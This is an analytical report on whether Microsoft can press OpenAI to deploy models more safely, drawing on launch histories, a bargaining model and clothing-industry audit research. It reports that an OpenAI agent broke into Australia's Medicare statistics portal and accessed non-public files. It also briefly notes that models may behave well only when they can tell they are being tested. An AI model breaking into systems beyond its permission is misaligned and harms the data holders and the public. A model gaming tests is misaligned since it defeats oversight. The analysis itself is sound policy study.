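Nadella had a point about real users. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, wrote two weeks after the launch that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". A tester who asks only three or four questions will never see this. But OpenAI had warned Microsoft, and the user in India had complained on Microsoft's own forum more than two months earlier. Fortune quoted a remark suggesting that the Microsoft representative who handled that complaint had no idea what the user was talking about.

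The remedy was also easy to apply. About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, which made the strange behaviour much rarer, and later relaxed the limit. It could have started with a low limit and raised it. Delaying the launch by a few weeks might have given Microsoft enough time to learn in private that a limit worked.

OpenAI's warning was correct, but its motives may have been mixed. ChatGPT was then running on an older model, so a slower launch of Bing chat would have given ChatGPT more time without a stronger competitor. OpenAI's call for caution was also inconsistent with its own conduct, since it had launched ChatGPT without telling its nonprofit directors.

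This is the best evidence of Microsoft acting against caution. It doesn't seem to have threatened OpenAI to get its way, and it didn't need to, because Bing was its own product and it had a licence to the model. OpenAI had just accepted a commitment of $10 billion from Microsoft and couldn't get computing anywhere else, so it was in a poor position to insist on more caution. The safety board might have been able to block the launch, but there is no public sign that OpenAI asked it to.

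### Who sent GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board?

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 produced sworn evidence about the safety board, most of it concerning arguments inside OpenAI.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new GPT model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. According to TokenFeed, a site that summarises AI news, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her complaint elsewhere in her testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

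The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, a former director of the nonprofit, named that model when she gave a similar account in her own deposition. According to a report of her testimony republished by Sarkari Forms, the model launched in India, but this probably conflates two events, since the Indian test involved an early version of GPT-4 about a year before.

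Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said that a board could not accept such conduct if Molo proved it. But Murati's evidence suggests that the review did take place, because she insisted on it. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety board.

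OpenAI had said that the board would "approve decisions to deploy" its most capable models, a description that Warren and Trahan quote in their letter. But if Murati had believed Altman, Microsoft's members would have lost their chance to examine GPT-4 Turbo because of a conversation between two OpenAI executives. They might have noticed when the model arrived on Azure, but by then OpenAI would have been close to launching it. In the published accounts, Murati insisted on the review, and none of them describes Microsoft asking for one.

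We shouldn't read too much into Microsoft's absence. Many of the internal documents became public through Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft was also a defendant, as GeekWire noted. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for evidence that Microsoft had ignored safety, but none to publicise an email in which, say, a Microsoft engineer asked OpenAI for another month of testing. Microsoft could have introduced such an email itself, but its defence didn't depend on showing that it had improved OpenAI's safety work.

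### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nadella learned of it only minutes before the public, according to Fortune (2024).

Three days later Nadella announced on X that Microsoft was hiring Altman, Greg Brockman and some of their colleagues to run a new AI research group. His post, quoted in Open Magazine's *A Dramatic Moment in the AI Revolution*, also promised them the resources they needed. Some journalists treated the move as complete, including Meyer (2023), who wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". Neither took up the job, because Altman was back in charge of OpenAI within days.

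Microsoft's offer made Altman's return much more likely. Most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Such a threat is weaker if hundreds of people have to look for jobs separately. Microsoft's offer let them move together and keep working with the computers they were used to and a licence to the models they had built. The directors still legally controlled OpenAI, but it could have been left with almost no staff.

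Microsoft probably never had more leverage than in that week. If the talks failed, it would get much of OpenAI's talent, at a cost it estimated at about $25 billion, and OpenAI would be close to collapse. Microsoft used that leverage for a commercial purpose, to protect the source of the models in its products.

It may also have worked against caution, but that depends on why the directors dismissed Altman, and people who were there disagree. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid". Reuters reported that its grievances included concern about "commercializing advances before understanding the consequences", a phrase that Warren and Trahan quote. But an internal OpenAI memo reported by The Information described the dismissal as a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance". Later testimony supports a middle view, that the directors' main complaint was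 that they couldn't trust what Altman told them, some of which concerned safety reviews.

Nadella may not have known any of this. The directors gave him almost no notice and published few details, so from his point of view, a few people had put Microsoft's most important partnership at risk without explaining why. He could also have argued that a mass resignation would be bad for safety, since OpenAI's safety researchers might have scattered along with everyone else.

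But Microsoft's offer helped remove three of the four directors who had voted against Altman. Directors who joined later knew this and may have hesitated to block a launch that Altman and the staff wanted. OpenAI's nonprofit has since gained a safety committee with clearer powers to halt releases, so the long-term effect is harder to judge.

During the crisis, Nadella said in a podcast interview, "We're never going to get back into a situation where we get surprised." Microsoft then obtained its observer seat and began building its own alternatives to OpenAI, both of which would protect it from another sudden change of leadership there.

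### What Suleyman wanted to know about o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which wrote out its steps in a "chain of thought".

During a video call that autumn, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, asked OpenAI's staff to explain how this worked and was annoyed that they had not given Microsoft the documentation, Holmes reported in The Information. Holmes cited someone on the call and two Microsoft employees whom colleagues had briefed. In October the New York Times reported that Suleyman had yelled at an OpenAI employee over delays in handing over technology, according to Beebom's *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees; Cracks Starting to Appear?*. The two reports may describe the same call.

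Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's software gave it a contractual basis for asking. In June 2024, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* that Suleyman had already been examining the algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. OpenAI also had a reason to be slow, because Suleyman's team was building competing models and the method behind o1 was among the most valuable things OpenAI could share with them.

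The reports describe a dispute over technology that OpenAI owed Microsoft, and nothing in them suggests that Suleyman wanted to delay or restrict the model. The documents could still have been useful for safety. Knowing how OpenAI had trained o1 to reason could have helped Microsoft judge whether the model's written steps reliably showed what it was doing, and whether Microsoft's own filters would catch a harmful plan in those steps.

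People inside OpenAI were having a separate argument about safety at the time. According to Fortune (2024), many employees thought o1 wasn't ready, but Altman pushed for the launch to strengthen OpenAI's reputation as the leader in AI. The staff who checked whether models could help someone make biological weapons, for instance, were in conflict with commercial teams that wanted products out quickly. Months earlier, a former employee had told the Washington Post that the safety work on another model, GPT-4o, was "rushed and not very solid", in an interview that Warren and Trahan cite.

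Microsoft could have strengthened the employees' position. OpenAI still ran everything on Azure in September 2024, so it would have found it hard to ignore a call from Nadella asking for two more weeks of testing. There is no report that he made one. He may not have known about the employees' doubts, since Fortune made them public only after o1 was released.

The o1 dispute also suggests that Microsoft may have trouble overseeing OpenAI's safety. Microsoft had a licence, and OpenAI needed its computers, yet OpenAI still held back information that Microsoft badly wanted. Test results showing that a model was dangerous might be even harder to get, because OpenAI would worry about delaying the release as well as helping a competitor. But OpenAI might share safety results more willingly than training methods, since a competitor can't use them to build a better model.

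### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out long tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The public did not learn of the break-in until late September.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that also show delays and worries among officials in Canberra.

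Microsoft doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the breach or the other agent incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. It may have had reason to act, because it sells OpenAI's models to companies and governments, some of which must have wondered whether an agent running on Azure might do the same. It could have asked OpenAI what went wrong, restricted similar agents in its own products, or told customers which protections applied to them.

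Microsoft also had reasons to keep quiet. It was a major customer of OpenAI and owns about a quarter of the company, so criticizing OpenAI as it prepared to sell shares to the public would have been awkward. Criticism would also have invited questions about Microsoft's use of the same models in Copilot. Microsoft's safety proposals that autumn covered its own models and the industry as a whole.

### Could Microsoft have acted in private?

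There also appears to be no well-known case of Microsoft delaying, restricting or refusing an OpenAI model on safety grounds. This is limited evidence, because such a decision could easily stay secret.

Microsoft could make an OpenAI release safer without anyone outside the two companies knowing. For example, its testers might tell OpenAI that a new model gives useful advice on making a toxin, and OpenAI might spend ten days training the model to refuse before launching it. If OpenAI had never announced a date, outsiders would not see a delay. The contract is confidential, and neither company would gain by telling customers that the first version was dangerous.

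A larger confrontation would be harder to hide. Journalists learned of Suleyman's anger about o1 and, in 2026, of Microsoft's threat to sue over the Amazon deal. If Nadella had threatened to keep a major model off Azure because it was unsafe, dozens of people at both companies would probably have known, and some OpenAI employees have been willing to speak publicly about safety. By June 2026 The Information had also reported that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns.

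Commercial disputes may leak more often than safety disputes, because executives sometimes use the press to improve their position in a negotiation. OpenAI's discussions about an antitrust complaint may have reached reporters this way. A Microsoft engineer who persuaded OpenAI to run another test would gain nothing from a leak and might lose OpenAI's cooperation the next time. Microsoft has therefore quite likely obtained small safety changes in private at times, but has probably never forced a long delay.

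Microsoft was openly cautious with Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI. Earlier in 2025 it had added DeepSeek's R1 to Azure unusually fast, and it had Grok 3 ready for its developer conference in May. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025, originally published by The Verge) reports that Microsoft became more careful after xAI's chatbot praised Hitler that summer, and began with a private preview of Grok 4. So Microsoft's managers will slow a release when they see a problem. But few of Microsoft's customers were waiting for Grok, and the problem was already in the news. Holding back an OpenAI model in 2025 would have hurt Microsoft far more, since Copilot relied on OpenAI's models and Azure was the only large cloud that could sell them through an API.

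Outsiders are now more likely to notice if Microsoft refuses to release an OpenAI model on Azure. Before April 2026, an OpenAI model missing from Azure was also missing from every other large cloud, so customers could attribute its absence to OpenAI's schedule. If a new OpenAI model now appears on Amazon's cloud but stays off Azure for a month, customers will ask Microsoft why.

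## Does hedging by both sides loosen or tighten Microsoft's hold on deployment safety?

Hedging by both sides has probably made it easier for Microsoft to get small safety changes from OpenAI and harder to get large ones. Microsoft can now refuse an OpenAI model and still have a good alternative for its products, but OpenAI loses much less when Microsoft refuses.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the partnership is worth 100, of which Microsoft gets 55 and OpenAI 45. If it ended, Microsoft could get 20 elsewhere and OpenAI 10, so each would lose 35.

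Microsoft then trains its own models and buys others from Anthropic, which raises its outside option from 20 to 40. The contract hasn't changed, so Microsoft would now lose only 15 if the partnership ended, while OpenAI would still lose 35. This makes Microsoft's threat to leave much more believable.

When OpenAI signs up Amazon and Oracle, its outside option rises from 10 to 40. Microsoft would still lose 15 from a break, but OpenAI would lose only 5, so OpenAI can ignore most threats and ask for a better contract. The mathematician John Nash proposed giving each side its outside option plus half of what the partnership adds. The two outside options total 80, so the partnership adds 20, and each side gets 40 + 10 = 50. Each would then lose 10 from a break.

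Suppose Microsoft wants OpenAI to test a new model for another month. OpenAI would lose 8 from the delay, and Microsoft thinks it would lose 20 from a release without the extra testing, through harm to its customers and its reputation. Threatening to leave works only if Microsoft would lose less than 20 by leaving and OpenAI would lose more than 8.

| Stage | Cost of a break to Microsoft | Cost of a break to OpenAI | Does Microsoft get the month of testing? |
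|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hedging | 35 | 35 | No, because leaving would hurt Microsoft more than the release |
| Microsoft hedges | 15 | 35 | Yes |
| OpenAI hedges too | 15 | 5 | No, because OpenAI would rather let Microsoft leave |
| They agree a new contract | 10 | 10 | Yes, but only just |

With the new contract, Microsoft can credibly threaten to leave over a problem that would cause it a loss of 15, a threat that would have been a bluff before either company hedged. But it can't win any concession that would make OpenAI lose more than 10, so it might get a month of testing but not six.

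The example assumes that the partnership stays worth 100 however much the companies hedge, which is doubtful because a company with two partners needs each one less. It also assumes that both companies know all the numbers, bargain equally well and can rewrite the contract once their options change. It leaves out Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. With a quarter of the shares, Microsoft would bear about a quarter of OpenAI's losses, so a break that cost OpenAI 35 would cost Microsoft nearly 9 more than the table shows.

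The least realistic assumption is that Microsoft can only stay or leave. Microsoft would be far more likely to keep one model off Azure for a few weeks, which would hurt both companies less. Withholding computers would hurt OpenAI much more than the 5 or 10 in the example, but Microsoft has a contract to supply them, and it could hardly shut down ChatGPT because it disliked one new model.

### The case that Microsoft's hold has tightened

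Microsoft now has other models to fall back on. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the company was already using its own models for some features. If Microsoft can replace a model to save money, it can also replace one that fails a safety test.

Buying from several suppliers also lets Microsoft compare them. If its testers ask three models for help attacking a water company's computers and only OpenAI's model helps, OpenAI can't easily argue that the problem is impossible to fix. When Microsoft had only one supplier of frontier models, it was harder to tell whether a weakness came from carelessness or from the limits of the technology.

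Few people, if any, seem to have made this argument about safety. Nadella and Suleyman made a commercial version of it when they warned companies against relying on a single model. The analyst David Berry also comes close with his point that OpenAI now has to compete for cloud companies' business, since a cloud company could consider safety when choosing which models to sell.

The best reply is that Microsoft may use its freedom to refuse models for reasons other than safety. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required users to let it keep their data for at least 30 days, or up to two years for flagged content, according to Hale (2026), in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Anthropic wanted the data for safety monitoring, but Microsoft's lawyers worried about confidential information, and the company kept the model out of the version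 of GitHub Copilot that its own staff use. It still began selling the model to customers on the day of its release, according to 新智元's *微软不敢给员工用的AI，转头卖给你！法务卡住最强Claude* (2026), which cites The Verge.

Microsoft had good reasons to protect its customers' data, and its staff could still use Anthropic's other models, so it could refuse this one with little difficulty. The episode supports the idea that having several models makes it easier to refuse one. But Microsoft was objecting to a safety measure, and it didn't let its objection delay sales.

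Microsoft can also offer a model to a few customers first, which is milder than refusing it. In September 2026 it began selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through a limited access programme, announced on its Azure blog (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). A limited start gives Microsoft time to notice misuse before many people have the model, but it is also a sensible way to ration scarce chips, so it isn't clear evidence of caution. Two months later Microsoft put the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on general sale and advertised it as "enterprise-ready from day one" (Microsoft, 2026).

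### The case that it has loosened

OpenAI can now sell a model through Amazon if Microsoft turns it down, and the new payment terms make a refusal even less of a threat. The two companies ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments in April 2026, so OpenAI now appears to earn nothing directly when Microsoft sells an OpenAI model on Azure. If Microsoft stopped selling the model, OpenAI would earn money from every customer who bought it elsewhere, so a refusal might now raise OpenAI's income rather than cut it, as it would have before.

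OpenAI also has more reason to distrust Microsoft's safety objections now that the two companies sell competing models. Microsoft's public safety proposals have already drawn this kind of suspicion. After it asked Congress for stricter safety rules in December 2026, Endicott (2026) wrote in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* that the proposals looked like an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. A private request to delay one competitor's product would look more suspicious than a public proposal.

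Microsoft can be right about a safety problem even though it competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI can check its claims. If Microsoft's testers found a way to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, they could send OpenAI the exact prompts, and OpenAI could quickly run them itself. Microsoft's commercial interest might even help, because it gives Microsoft a good reason to look hard for flaws. OpenAI's suspicion of a competitor matters more when the evidence is open to interpretation, for example about whether a model behaves well only because it can tell that it is being tested.

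Microsoft also has a financial interest in some of OpenAI's riskiest products. An AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers one question, so Azure can earn more from it. Agents can also do more damage, as the Medicare breach showed.

This incentive is weak while chips are scarce and Microsoft has other customers waiting for them. It would strengthen if Microsoft had half-empty data centres, because OpenAI's new products might then be the quickest way to fill them.

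Endicott and Corden each make part of this argument, but neither was writing about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's releases. Nobody well known seems to have combined the parts.

### Does Microsoft spend its leverage on other things?

A more sceptical view is that these changes hardly matter for deployment safety, because Microsoft uses whatever leverage it has to get better commercial terms. The known terms of its agreements with OpenAI and the known disputes between them mostly fit this view. So does Microsoft's move to its own models, which Wheatley (2026) attributes to cost-cutting in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*.

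The worked example shows why this could be a problem for safety. Suppose Microsoft had asked for a new contract as soon as it diversified, before OpenAI had found any alternatives. Under Nash's rule, Microsoft would have received 65, a gain of 10, and OpenAI 35. OpenAI would then have lost 25 from a break instead of 35, and Microsoft would have lost 25 instead of 15. The better deal would therefore have weakened the threat of a break, which Microsoft could have used to get more testing.

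No prominent commentator appears to argue this about Microsoft and OpenAI, but people have long made a similar argument about clothing companies. Big brands require the factories that supply them to follow codes of conduct on wages, hours and safety. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) explains that some researchers suspect the codes mainly placate critics. Nike, for example, found that its own purchasing practices had led factories to break its limits on overtime. Microsoft could similarly undermine its own safety standards if it pressed OpenAI to deliver new models quickly.

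The best reply also comes from the clothing industry. A company can leave its leverage unused for years and then start using it. Gap, the American clothing retailer, rarely dropped a factory over working conditions before 2016. It changed its approach after new managers arrived and after the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh, which killed more than a thousand people. Microsoft's behavior so far is therefore an imperfect guide to what it would do after a serious AI accident. If it wanted to act then, its remaining leverage would matter a great deal.

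### What clothing factories show about pressure from buyers

Researchers don't yet have a good study of how AI companies respond to safety demands from their partners. The clothing industry has much better data, because brands have inspected thousands of factories and kept the results.

The most direct evidence on whether a buyer's share of a factory's business affects how the factory treats workers comes from Nike. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, used audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries. In an early analysis of 311 factories, they found that a factory that worked only for Nike scored about 9 points lower, out of 100, than a similar factory that did almost no work for it. They had expected factories that did more of their work for Nike to treat workers better, since Nike would have more influence there. When they accounted for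 region, the gap fell to about 4.5 points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

The result is evidence against the idea that a supplier behaves better the more it depends on one buyer. If the same holds for AI, OpenAI won't necessarily become less careful as it depends less on Microsoft. But the result doesn't mean that depending on Nike made factories worse. Nike may have placed its largest orders with factories that were cheap for other reasons, or factories with several customers may have had several sets of inspectors.

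Gap's experience suggests that a believable threat to leave matters more. Its auditors check factories for more than 700 kinds of violation, from blocked fire exits to unpaid benefits. A formula turns the results into a score, and factories below a cutoff fail. Amengual and Distelhorst compared factories that narrowly failed with otherwise very similar factories that narrowly passed. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is nearly as good as an experiment because a factory can't control whether it scores just above or just below the cutoff.

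Until 2016, a factory that failed got an improvement plan and help from Gap's staff, but was rarely penalized. From mid-2016, Gap's purchasing managers also told these factories that they could lose their orders, and Gap began dropping more of those that kept failing.

| | Help without penalties | Help with the threat of losing orders |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2014 | 2016–2019 |
| Effect of failing on the next audit score | About 1 point lower, indistinguishable from zero | 11.6 points higher |
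| Likely range of the effect | 4.0 points lower to 1.6 points higher | 2.8 to 20.4 points higher |

The improvement after 2016 was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a change in policy. It made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. The effect was bigger for factories that had supplied Gap for longer, perhaps because they had more to lose. The study didn't test whether the effect also depended on how much of a factory's output Gap bought.

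Evidence from Cambodia seems to point the other way. In *Channels of Buyer Influence and Labor Standard Compliance*, Oka (2010) combined inspections by the United Nations' International Labour Organization with a survey of factory managers. She found no evidence that frequent visits and warnings from buyers improved working conditions. Conditions were better in factories that supplied reputation-conscious brands and worse in those that sold through agents looking for the best deal.

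The Gap and Cambodian results can be reconciled. Oka notes that buyers rarely cancelled orders over working conditions, so factory managers had little reason to take a warning seriously. Buyers may also have given most of their warnings to the worst factories, which would make the warnings look useless even if they helped. Gap's results are a better test because it changed its policy for all its suppliers and carried out its threats.

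A company can also drop bad suppliers but do little to reward good ones. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019), in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, studied a sportswear company with about 70 factories, which they call "Active". It persuaded factories to improve and dropped some that didn't, but those that improved did not get more orders. One large supplier with 13 violations in spring 2012 had fixed them by mid-2014, yet its orders stayed about the same. Amengual and colleagues attribute this to the company's stable relationships with suppliers, which made it hard to move orders. They also cite research across 36 countries in which exporters that improved did get more business, so Active may not be typical.

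Microsoft could move work between suppliers more easily than Active. Its software already picks the model for most Copilot queries, so it could send more of them to whichever supplier did best on safety tests. But this would put little pressure on OpenAI if Microsoft pays nothing extra for using OpenAI's models. It would put more pressure on Anthropic if Anthropic earns more when people use Claude in Copilot.

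The comparison with Gap has limits. Gap had more than a thousand factories to choose from, while Microsoft has only a few possible suppliers of frontier models. A factory inspector can see a blocked fire exit, but testers often disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Gap's power also came from buying clothes, while Microsoft's power over OpenAI now comes mostly from supplying computers. The Gap result still suggests, at least, that help and criticism may do little unless the supplier thinks it will lose something by ignoring them. Microsoft has not published a pass mark for OpenAI's models like the one Gap used, or a penalty for falling short of one.

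### Could several clouds and customers press together?

If Microsoft refuses a model, OpenAI can go to Amazon, but it would have far fewer alternatives if Amazon, Google and Oracle refused the model too. In the worked example, OpenAI's outside option might fall from 40 back to 10, and it would lose 40 from a break instead of 10. Acting together, the cloud companies could demand much more than Microsoft can alone.

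Cloud providers would find it hard to keep refusing a model together. Each would gain customers by being the only one to sell a popular new model, so each would suspect the others of preparing to give in. Their interests also differ, since Amazon owns shares in OpenAI, Oracle has built huge data centres for it, and Google competes with it. An agreement between competitors to refuse a supplier's product might also break competition law, even if they made it for good reasons.

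Clothing brands share factory inspections without agreeing to boycott anyone. Better Work, a programme run by the ILO and the World Bank's International Finance Corporation, inspected more than 1,400 factories in seven countries in 2018. Brands often use its reports instead of sending their own auditors, and each brand decides for itself what to do about a bad one. A factory manager who fails an inspection therefore has to worry about every customer who reads the report. Cloud companies could do the same with an AI model. One trusted laboratory would test it, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google would each decide whether to sell it.

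In September 2026, Suleyman called for the leading AI laboratories to coordinate on safety, which he said would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). If an independent body held the models' test results, OpenAI could no longer dismiss a safety concern as Microsoft's attempt to slow down a competitor.

OpenAI might also object less to a delay that applied to everyone. A month of extra testing hurts OpenAI mainly because customers may go elsewhere in the meantime, and it would lose fewer of them if Anthropic and Google had to wait too. Bishop reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were all calling for slower AI development that September, so OpenAI might accept a delay set by a group even if it would refuse one set by Microsoft.

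Large customers such as banks and government departments could help by requiring an independent safety report before they buy an AI agent, just as many already ask for proof that a supplier's computers are secure. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI would have to take the requirement seriously if enough of them adopted it. These customers would have less influence over ChatGPT's consumers, most of whom won't read a safety report before opening the app.

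A law would solve the coordination problem more reliably. In its December 2026 proposals, Microsoft argues that safety "cannot rest with model developers alone" because cloud companies and others see different risks and control different safeguards. It wants governments to be able to restrict a developer's access to computing in serious cases. Microsoft could then cut off a dangerous model's computing without worrying that Amazon would supply it instead, because the rule would bind Amazon too.

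### Can outside auditors do better than a partner?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. The six companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026, but Microsoft isn't among them. Duball describes the accord as part of a self-regulatory approach in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House published the dates in early December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

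| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

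An auditor has advantages over Microsoft. It doesn't sell a competing model, so OpenAI has less reason to hide test results from it or to doubt its motives. It could also examine models that OpenAI uses only internally, and its findings would apply to a model wherever OpenAI sold it.

But the promise is only to hire an auditor by the end of December. The accord sets no date for the auditor to finish, as Stan notes, so OpenAI could meet the deadline and still release several models before anyone reported on them. The companies also choose their auditors and presumably pay them. Oka describes the same problem in the clothing industry, where audit firms often depend on income from the factories they inspect. The ILO's inspectors in Cambodia are more independent because the factories don't pay them directly.

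The auditors also have no known power to stop a release. If nobody at OpenAI has to act on their reports, the audits could achieve as little as Gap's did before 2016.

Another party could impose the consequences. The nonprofit's safety committee can already halt a release, and an independent report would give its members information that doesn't come from managers. Microsoft could announce that it won't sell any frontier model on Azure, including Claude and its own models, until an outside auditor has tested it. OpenAI could still launch elsewhere, but it would have to explain to customers why its model, unlike its competitors' models, had no report.

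Cambodia has tried a similar division of labour. The ILO's inspectors could report on factories but couldn't punish them, and the government was too weak to enforce its own labour law. Brands often enforced standards instead, by reading the reports and demanding changes. The system began with a 1999 trade agreement in which the United States offered to let in more Cambodian clothing if working conditions improved. The Cambodian government made inspections compulsory for every exporter, so no factory could avoid them by finding a less demanding customer.

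The White House accord has no such rule. OpenAI has agreed to an audit, but the law doesn't require one, and Amazon and Microsoft can sell its models whether or not an auditor approves. Microsoft's proposal for compulsory government testing would close part of this gap. Until a government adopts something like it, Microsoft could do more for safety by making independent tests a condition of sale on Azure than by arguing with OpenAI in private about each new model.
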